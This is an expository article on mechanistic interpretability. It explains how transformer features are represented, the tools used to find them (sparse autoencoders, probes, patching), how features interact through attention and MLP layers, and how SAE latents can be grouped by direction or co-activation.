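# Identifying and Grouping Interacting Features in Transformer Activations

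## Features in a transformer's activations and the tools that find them

A transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer to produce an output. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they don't choose what the numbers represent. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what they represent. Much of its work assumes that an activation breaks down into features, which are recognisable properties of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "the previous word was *Nobel*", and that several can be present at once.

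A list of features does not show how they work together. The effects of two features may simply add, or one feature may change the effect of the other. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer moves information and of what each of the usual tools can and cannot establish.

### The residual stream and the layers

A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

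Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Leaving out some rescaling, one pair does this to the vector x at a given position:

x_mid = x + attention(x, vectors at other positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention layer carries information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each token it can draw on, which gives each of those tokens a weight. The head then mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the current position. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. One simple choice of function is ReLU, which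 leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, an MLP layer could only produce weighted sums of its inputs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example, much simpler than real circuits, of how attention and MLP layers work together. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". One MLP neuron at that position then responds to the mixture of the two and raises the score of "Prize".

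A transformer's output depends on its task. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Search engines use transformers differently. A bi-encoder runs the query and the document through the network separately, produces one vector for each, and compares the two vectors, usually with a dot product. Search engines can store the document vectors in an index, which makes searching millions of documents practical, but no attention head can compare a query word with a document word. A cross-encoder takes the query and the document joined into one text and outputs a single relevance score. Its attention layers can match words across the two, but the full model has to run for every pair. Search engines therefore use it mainly as a reranker, on a short list that a bi-encoder or a word-counting formula such as BM25 has already retrieved. Engineers also make rerankers from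 large language models by putting the query and document into one prompt and fine-tuning the model (training it further) until a number computed from its final activation works as a relevance score.

### Features as directions, and superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on are present, the activation is

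x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where w₁ is the direction for feature 1. Only this last step has to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words in a very complicated way, but once the earlier layers have worked it out, they can record the answer by adding one direction.

If all the directions had to be at right angles, a 1,000-dimensional vector could hold only 1,000 features. In superposition, a vector holds more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, a two-dimensional vector can hold three features whose directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and apply ReLU. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with each of the other two it is −½.

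If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the reading gives the correct pair at half strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. These errors, called interference, matter little as long as the features are sparse (rarely active), because then they are seldom active at the same time.

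Small networks learn such arrangements in training. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features that were active most of the time, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active on only 5% of inputs, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much carries over to real models. But superposition would explain why a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. It also makes it harder to study how features combine, because two features with overlapping directions interfere with each other's measurements even if no layer has combined them.

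### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

If activations are sums of a few directions out of very many, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for this. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations of a model that stays fixed, and it has two steps:

z = sparsify(ReLU(Ex + b))

x̂ = Dz + c

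The encoder matrix E turns the activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the latents. The sparsify step sets nearly all of them to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. The decoder matrix D rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation. The terms b and c are constant offsets. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂; some versions enforce sparsity with a penalty on active latents instead of a separate step. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, aiming for 80 or 160 active latents on a typical token.

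The second equation expands to x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with one column of D for each latent. The decoder can only add these terms, so an active latent contributes its own direction, scaled by its activation, regardless of which other latents are active. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the problem with the word "Starbucks". An SAE can use a separate latent for the company, but then nothing in the dictionary connects it with "star" or "coffee". Or it can use the "star" and "coffee" latents together, but then the result looks the same as a passage that happens to mention both. We learn little from either outcome about how the transformer itself arrives at "Starbucks". Because additivity is built into the SAE, finding it in the SAE's output is not evidence that the transformer combines features that way.

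Two variants change what the network has to reproduce. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so its latents approximate the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed it for tracing features through MLP layers in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers, so a feature that persists through ten layers need not appear as ten separate latents.

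A latent of any of these kinds is only a candidate for a feature. Some features may need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the latents divided it into arcs, with more latents giving shorter arcs. In their worst-case simulation, one such feature used up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. They could not say whether real SAEs behave like this. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that around half or more of the latent activity in late layers came from latents that closely match a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents varied more from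 one training run to the next, which makes it harder to treat them as parts of the model.

### Probes and interventions

To use a probe, the researcher instead picks a property in advance, collects activations from inputs with and without it, and trains a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the property from the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the model is kept simple because a powerful enough probe could compute the property itself, which would make success trivial. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to find many kinds of grammatical and other information in activations.

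An accurate probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet copying the activation at a single position into another run transferred the task 0% of the time. Transfer required copying nearly all the positions together. The information therefore did affect the output, but the probe's accuracy at one position didn't predict the effect of copying that position alone.

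Researchers test whether a feature or component matters by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes it by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it on those inputs. But the behaviour can survive the ablation of a component that normally contributes to it, because other components sometimes compensate. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of what the ablated one had contributed.

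Patching is more selective than ablation. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Louvre run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Because the two prompts share the same language and grammar, the patch preserves information about both, whereas an ablation could damage it.

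The direction of a patch determines what it tests. In the Nobel example, the clean prompt could be "Nobel Peace" and the corrupted prompt two random words. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests which components are necessary, and it identifies the word vectors, the attention head and the neuron. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests which are sufficient, and it identifies only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" doesn't help while "Peace" is still missing.

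Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation, or raises its latent, to see whether the behaviour appears. He et al. looked for latents that were active while a Qwen3 model was refusing a harmful request, and could push the model towards refusal by intervening on selected ones. Steering shows that a direction can produce an effect, but Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that it may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature, and that both steering and ablation can put the model in a state that no real input would cause.

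### Three claims about a combination

Suppose a researcher studying the Nobel circuit finds two latents at the position of "Peace", one for "the previous word is *Nobel*" and one for "the current word is *Peace*". Three claims about these latents are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the features occur together, which can be established by counting the tokens on which both latents are active. But this count mostly reflects the text, in which "Peace" often follows "Nobel", and it would be the same if no later layer used either feature.

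If a probe can tell "Nobel Peace" apart from "Nobel" alone and "Peace" alone, that does not necessarily mean the model has formed a combined feature. Let n and p be 1 when the respective feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Even if the activation is just the sum of the two feature directions, a linear probe can combine them itself by computing n + p − 1.5, which is positive only when both are present. Detecting "exactly one of the two" is a harder test. For any weighted sum of n and p plus a constant, the scores for "Nobel only" and "Peace only" add up to the same total as the scores for "both" and "neither", so the first two can't both be positive while the other two are negative. If a linear probe does detect "exactly one", the model has done more than add the two features, though later layers might not use the result.

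The strongest claim is that the model computes with the combination. Imagine two models that differ only in how the features affect the score of "Prize":

| Features present | Score in a model that adds | Score in a model that combines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Nobel" only | 1 | 0 |
| "Peace" only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

On the same text, the two models show identical co-occurrence, and the probe n + p − 1.5 works equally well on both. Ablating "Nobel" when both features are present lowers the score from 2 to 1 in the model that adds and from 2 to 0 in the model that combines, so a drop in the score doesn't by itself show whether the features interact. Telling the models apart requires the score with each feature alone, with both, and with neither. In the model that adds, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. In the model that combines, neither feature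 has an effect alone, but together they raise the score by 2. Researchers call this difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects an interaction.

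## How a transformer builds new features from earlier ones

Features in a transformer can interact only through steps that are not weighted sums, however many layers the model has. Transformers contain only a few kinds of such step, and most of the computation between them is addition. The 2021 framework that introduced the term residual stream makes this addition explicit. Elhage and colleagues analysed small models with attention layers but no MLP layers, and left out constant offsets and normalisation to simplify the algebra.

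### A transformer as a sum of paths

Take a model with one attention layer and one head. Let t_j stand for the token at position j, W_E for the matrix that turns a token into its starting vector, and W_U for the matrix that turns a final activation into logits. The head has a weight A_ij for how strongly position i attends to position j, and a matrix W_OV for what it copies from there. The logits at position i are

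logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_j A_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

Each term is a path from a token to the output. The first path skips the head, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The second path runs through the head, which adds information from earlier tokens.

With two layers of one head each, the paths correspond to the terms of (1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁. One path skips both heads, two go through a single head, and one goes through both. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths, and the logits are still the sum of their contributions.

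This expansion treats the attention weights as fixed. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, recording the weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the tokens' contributions add together. An attention-only model is therefore nonlinear only in how it computes its attention weights.

A single head is limited in what it can combine. Suppose it raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its attention weight on "keep" can depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", but what it copies from "keep" can't. So it must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

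### Heads that build on other heads

An attention head in the second layer reads a residual stream that contains the first layer's outputs. It computes its queries, keys and values from that stream, so it can build on an earlier head's output through any of the three.

In value-composition (V-composition), the second head passes on information that the first head moved. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous token can together carry information two positions forward. Such a pair acts like one additional head with its own attention pattern and copying matrix, and it corresponds to the h₂h₁ path above. In query-composition and key-composition (Q- and K-composition), the first head's output instead changes where the second head attends, which no fixed sum of paths can reproduce.

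The best-known example of K-composition is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "Marie Curie met Marie" and suppose each word is one token. A previous-token head in the first layer adds to each position a transformed copy of the token before it:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the query "Marie" |
|---|---|---|---|
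| 1 | Marie | nothing | no |
| 2 | Curie | Marie | yes |
| 3 | met | Curie | no |
| 4 | Marie | met | no |

At position 4, the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "Marie". Its keys depend on the copies that the first head added, not on the tokens themselves, so the best match is position 2. The induction head attends there, copies the token "Curie", and raises the score of "Curie" as the next word. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. Someone who examined only the induction head would see "Marie" attending to "Curie" but miss the first head, which makes the match possible.

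Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They later found a bug in their measurements of how strongly heads compose. The corrected measurements still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is somewhat more complicated than the two-head version.

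In large models, the evidence for induction heads comes more from their behaviour than from their weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as any head that continues a repeated sequence in this way, because weights are much harder to analyse once a model has MLP layers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scores each head by its average attention from a token to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the same token. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. Copying is a less useful marker because nearly all heads do some of it, according to earlier work reviewed in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). A high attention score shows where a head attends, but doesn't establish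 that K-composition with a previous-token head is the reason.

### Where features can interact

The match between query and key is one of the places where a transformer multiplies features instead of adding them. Write the activation at the current position as x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … and the activation at another position as y = b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …, where the w's are feature directions. Leaving out a constant, the attention score between the two positions is

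score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (W_Q w_i) · (W_K w_j)

Each term in the score multiplies the strength of a feature at one position by the strength of a feature at the other, so it is zero if either feature is absent. If the other position stays the same, the contributions of two features at the same position simply add.

The softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Raising one token's score therefore lowers the other tokens' weights. Two features whose effects on a score simply add can still interact in their effect on the weight. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, both with a score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.5. A feature that adds 2 to the first token's score raises its weight to 0.88, and a second feature that also adds 2 would do the same by itself. Together they raise the weight to only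 0.98, an increase of 0.48 rather than the 0.76 obtained by summing their separate increases.

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a feature that changes the attention pattern also scales the effect of every feature the head copies. Holding the attention weights fixed therefore makes the rest of the attention layer linear.

In an MLP layer, the input to each neuron is a weighted sum of features, and the features start to interact only when the neuron applies its nonlinear function. Let n and p again be 1 when the "Nobel" and "Peace" features are present and 0 when they are absent. A neuron that computes ReLU(n + p − 1) outputs 0 for either feature alone and 1 for both. If the layer multiplies that output by 2 and adds it to the score of "Prize", the result is exactly the model that combines the features. The input to a neuron that computes ReLU(n + p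 + 1) is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the effects of the two features add. Whether a neuron makes two features interact depends on its constant offset and on which other features are active.

Normalisation is the least obvious case. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. Subtracting the average and applying learned weights are both linear, up to a constant, but dividing by the vector's size is not. If a vector contains only one feature, with strength 1, that feature still has strength 1 after the vector is divided by its length. Adding a second feature of equal strength at right angles lowers the first feature's value after division to 0.71. Each feature weakens the other, even though no head or neuron has combined them. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable scaling of all paths through the layer, which makes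 paths through different layers hard to compare.

All the other steps are additive: looking up token vectors; forming queries, keys, values and neuron inputs; adding results to the residual stream; and computing the logits. Language models then apply one more softmax to turn logits into probabilities, so features whose effects add in the logits may still appear to interact if a researcher measures probabilities.

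Path expansion works best for attention, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves out much of the model. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads depend on them.

### Three meanings of "compositional"

When researchers call a transformer compositional, they may mean that its components form chains, as in the induction circuit. They may instead mean that its representations share parts, or that it generalises to combinations absent from its training.

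Components that work in sequence don't necessarily produce a representation with parts. In the Nobel circuit, a head and a neuron work in sequence, but the neuron's output for "Nobel Peace" could be a direction unrelated to the one for "Nobel Chemistry". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a similar point about network diagrams in which a single unit is labeled "A&B". Only the label has parts, and the network would run identically if the unit were labeled differently.

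Reusable parts also do not guarantee that behaviour generalises. A model could have separate directions for colours and shapes and represent every colour-shape pair as a sum of two of them, but its later layers could have learned correct responses only to the pairs in the training data. The model would then represent a new pair correctly and still give a wrong answer.

A model's outputs are also a poor guide to the intermediate steps that produced them. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), the model could reach the same answers by squaring first or by adding and subtracting first. To find out which it did, they tested each hypothesised intermediate result by learning a mask that switches off some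 of a layer's weights, so that the remaining weights give similar outputs for inputs that share that result. This worked for a² and −b² but failed for a + b and a − b. Ablating the weights found for a² and −b² confirmed that the model depended on them.

Lepori and colleagues trained a model on two tasks that shared one intermediate result. Ablating the circuit for the shared result destroyed performance on both tasks. Ablating a circuit for a result that only one task needed destroyed performance on that task but left some on the other. So the model reused a component across the two tasks, but because it had been trained on both, the experiment doesn't show whether it could use the same component in a new task. A nonlinear probe also reliably decoded a result that the current task did not need.

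### Keeping track of who did what to whom

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They argued that both thoughts are made of the same parts in different arrangements, and that neural networks of the time had no such parts. They thought spreading a concept over many neurons didn't help, because a pattern across neurons can still be a single indivisible symbol.

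A representation built by simple addition has reusable parts but loses their arrangement. If "John loves Mary" is represented as John + loves + Mary, then "Mary loves John" has the same representation. Adding vectors for the roles doesn't fix this, because John + agent + Mary + patient is the same sum whichever of the two is the agent.

One possible solution is to use separate features for John-as-agent and John-as-patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that these features would be no more related to each other than any other two, so nothing would lead the network to acquire both. They also pointed out that the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} doesn't determine whom John loves. Features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would specify this, but a network would need roughly as many of them as there are sentences. They accepted that a network could implement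 a symbol-processing machine, but argued that the symbol processing would then provide the explanation.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began his work as a response. He multiplies each filler (such as John) by its role (such as agent) before adding. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, contains every product of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. Let

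John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1)

Then John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient is a table of numbers with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Swapping the two people gives rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two sentences now have different tables. To find the agent in the first table, we take the dot product of each row with the agent vector and halve the results, which gives (1, 0), the vector for John. Smolensky's earlier paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, explains that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent and each role has one filler.

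The case of Bill and Sally needs a third factor for the relation, as in John ⊗ agent ⊗ loves. This avoids a separate primitive feature for every sentence, but each new factor multiplies the length of the vector. With 1,000 entries per factor, adding a third factor increases the vector's length from a million entries to a billion.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a family of schemes that represent the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are different fixed matrices. Swapping x and y changes the result, but the vector need not get any longer. An attention layer does something similar when it adds a transformed copy of one token's vector to another's. In the induction circuit, position 2 holds "Curie" plus a transformed "Marie", so the next layer can distinguish a current "Marie" from a previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas note that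 the analogy is inexact, partly because a head's matrix can carry only some of the directions.

For fixed roles, Smolensky's product is also a matrix applied to the filler. So in both schemes, John contributes a term that doesn't depend on who fills the other role. A model can therefore record who did what to whom without any interaction between the two people's features.

If activations have the form x + Ay, with m possible features in each part, a sparse autoencoder is likely to find 2m directions, one for each feature and one for its transformed copy. Wattenberg and Viégas, who call the copies echo features, derived this for an idealised case and left open how often it happens in real networks. Nothing in the dictionary links an echo to its original, just as nothing linked John-as-agent to John-as-patient, but the matrix A would.

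### Composition and superposition compete for space

Representing parts separately takes more neurons than are needed to distinguish their combinations. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) compares several ways of representing coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, a local code uses 16 neurons, one for each pair. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A dense code uses only four, because four neurons have 16 on/off patterns, enough to give each pair its own.

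The next layer can use a weighted sum of the local code to pick out red circles and blue squares while leaving out red squares and blue circles. It can't do this with the compositional code, for the same reason that a linear probe can't detect "exactly one of the two" in a plain sum. The compositional code also can't distinguish a red circle and a blue square shown together from a red square and a blue circle, because both pairs turn on the same four neurons. However, it lets a later neuron respond to "red" whatever the shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on the local code too, but Olah argues that the local code has no "red" feature, only features for pairs.

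The dense code is an extreme form of superposition. Olah sees a conflict between representing combinations of a few features and representing many items that don't combine, because both use the same limited set of patterns. A group of m on/off neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so m neurons can represent at most m such features. If only one item is present at a time, the same neurons can represent a number of items that grows exponentially with m, although retrieving them takes a nonlinear step.

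Sparse features fall between these extremes. Most of their combinations never occur, so a network can represent other features with the unused patterns. One of the codes Olah discusses puts colours in superposition with other colours and shapes with other shapes, which makes sense if each object has only one colour and one shape.

### A circuit that learned to compose functions

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced a case in which all three meanings of "compositional" seem to apply to the same model. Each prompt defines some symbols as colours and gives worked examples of some functions. For instance, a prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and show that "A S D" gives "pink red". The model then has to infer that S swaps its two arguments and answer "B S A" with "red blue".

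The model had two encoder layers, which process the prompt, and two decoder layers, which produce the answer. Each attention layer had eight heads. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 98% of 2,000 new ones correctly. The new prompts could include individual definitions from training but not whole combinations of them, so memorising answers would not have worked.

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This method replaces one component's output with its average, but only along the route into one chosen later component, and then measures the change. They found a circuit that produces the first word of "red blue" as follows:

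1. Each symbol in the definitions attends to its copy in the question and picks up its position there. A gets "third" and B gets "first".
2. Each colour attends to its symbol and takes over that position, so red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. In the worked example "A S D = pink red", pink attends both to D and to S. Together these indicate that pink came from the third item on the left.
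4. In the decoder, the first answer slot attends to pink, the first colour on the right of the example, and picks up "third".
5. An output head uses that "third" as its query, matches it with the key of red, and copies "red".

For the second word, the decoder moves to the next colour in the worked example, which leads to "first" and therefore to blue. The circuit uses both Q- and K-composition. One chain of heads puts positions from the question into the output head's keys, another puts positions from the worked example into its queries, and the query-key product matches them. The match depends on position rather than particular symbols or colours, so the same circuit can handle new combinations.

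To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B where it enters the first step, and held the output head's queries fixed. If the head matches positions, its attention should move from red to blue, and it did. This is better evidence than an ablation that only makes the model worse, because position matching implies which wrong colour the head should attend to.

The third step is less certain. Ablating either the encoder head that attends to D or the one that attends to S disrupted the position information, so the model needs both. Keeping only those two encoder heads preserved the information. Tang and colleagues hypothesise that the model compares the two positions to work out where D stands relative to S, but the head-by-head account doesn't show how it makes the comparison.

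They also state several limits. The model was small, and nobody knows whether larger models contain circuits this clear. Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work. The swap redirected the output head's attention, but they did not show a complete change in the words the model produced, because several other heads do similar jobs and a full test would have to change them all together.

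## Grouping features that fire together or point in similar directions

Tang and colleagues could trace their circuit because they knew the task and what an answer required. Training an SAE on a language model instead produces thousands of latents with no indication of which belong together, so researchers look for feature groups automatically. They compute a similarity for every pair of latents, divide the resulting network into clusters, and check whether the clusters differ from what chance would produce. Two latents may count as similar because their decoder directions are close or because they fire (become active) on the same text, and these two measures can disagree. Researchers compute both without intervening on the model, so a cluster is only a hypothesis about which features the model uses together.

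### Latents with similar directions

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week around a circle. An SAE could describe the circle's plane with two latents, but it would then usually need both at once. Because training rewards sparsity, it is more likely to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle, with only a few active for any one day. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this argument to search for features that need more than one dimension. They compared decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. For the language model Mistral 7B, the procedure was:

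1. Link each of the SAE's 65,536 latents to the two latents with the most similar decoder vectors.
2. Remove every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
3. Treat each set of latents that is still connected as a cluster.
4. Run the SAE on many activations, set all latents outside the cluster to zero, and decode the rest. Skip tokens on which no latent in the cluster fires.
5. Plot the decoded vectors along the directions in which they vary most (their principal components) and look for shapes.

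Latents in the same cluster don't all have to be similar to one another. If seven latents point to the corners of a regular heptagon, adjacent latents have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while those furthest apart have −0.90. Only the links between adjacent latents pass the cutoff, but they form a ring that connects all seven. Engels and colleagues found that a low cutoff merged all the latents into one cluster, a high one isolated them, and a range in between recovered the weekday cluster. The number of neighbours in step 1 had little effect.

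Engels et al. checked about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 feature clusters in layer 8 of Mistral and found days and months arranged in order around circles, but no other clear cases. For GPT-2 small, they used spectral clustering, which splits a network into a chosen number of parts so that few strong links connect different parts. Among 1,000 clusters, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century.

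Points within these clusters usually varied most in the feature's intensity, so the clusters were shaped more like cones than circles. This may ease the earlier worry that SAEs could use up their latents on such features, because SAEs in toy experiments by Michaud and colleagues did not keep dividing up shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre.

A round plot could still come from separate features that happen to share a cluster. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible in either of two cases. Its coordinates may be statistically independent after some rotation, as latitude and longitude might be. Or it may be a mixture of simpler features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog with one direction each. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so they compute two scores:

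S = minimum over rotations of I(a; b)

M = maximum over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

Here f is a point in the plane, and a and b are its coordinates after a rotation. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. On a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, whatever the rotation, so S is high. M is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow straight band, whose width depends on ε (0.1 in these tests). M is low for a circle because its points are spread out, whereas many of the points in a mixture fall into one band.

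Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), and days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The scores therefore narrow the search, but they don't identify multi-dimensional features on their own. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters, and whether most multi-dimensional features need more than two dimensions.

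Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has the circles too, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set its components outside the circle's plane to their average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle.

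They had fitted this probe to activations from the task itself, so they also tested the plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the effect as the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The cluster's plane gave −2.01 and the fitted plane gave −2.58. Two layers earlier, the cluster's plane still gave −2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. These results give the weekday cluster in Mistral causal support that clustering alone could not provide.

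### Latents that fire together

Two latents on opposite sides of a circle can belong to the same feature even if they never fire on the same token, while neighbouring latents are more likely to fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such latents to place cells in the hippocampus. Each place cell fires when an animal is in one small region of space, so the combination of active cells indicates the animal's location. Counting how often latents fire together is therefore another way to find the parts of a continuous feature, and it can also link latents that point in unrelated directions.

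Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through the language model Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 latents in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. They compared five measures of co-activation. If two latents fire a and b times in N blocks or tokens, the phi coefficient is

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b))

where m₁₁ counts the cases in which both fire, m₀₀ those in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those in which only one does. Phi is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always fire together.

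Suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, 50 of them shared. Then m₁₁, m₁₀ and m₀₁ are all 50, m₀₀ is 9,850, and phi is 490,000 / 990,000, or about 0.49. Now suppose a different SAE splits one of the latents into two. Each half fires 50 times, 25 of them with the other original latent. The table compares the measures, writing c for the number of shared firings:

| Measure | Definition | Before the split | After the split | If independent |
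|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | as above | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Jaccard | c / (a + b − c) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Dice | 2c / (a + b) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Overlap | c / min(a, b) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Simple matching | share of tokens on which both or neither fire | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The split lowers phi from 0.49 to 0.35 although the language model is the same, and a cutoff of 0.4 would remove the link. Overlap doesn't change, but it gives the maximum score to any latent that fires only where a broader one does, even if the broader one fires on almost every token. Simple matching barely distinguishes associated latents from independent ones, because both are inactive on most tokens.

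After computing the similarities, Li and colleagues applied spectral clustering. With two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English cluster split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. To test whether latents that fire together also have similar directions, they compared these clusters with clusters based on cosine similarity, and trained a classifier to predict a latent's cluster from its decoder vector. Of the five measures, phi gave the best match in both tests.

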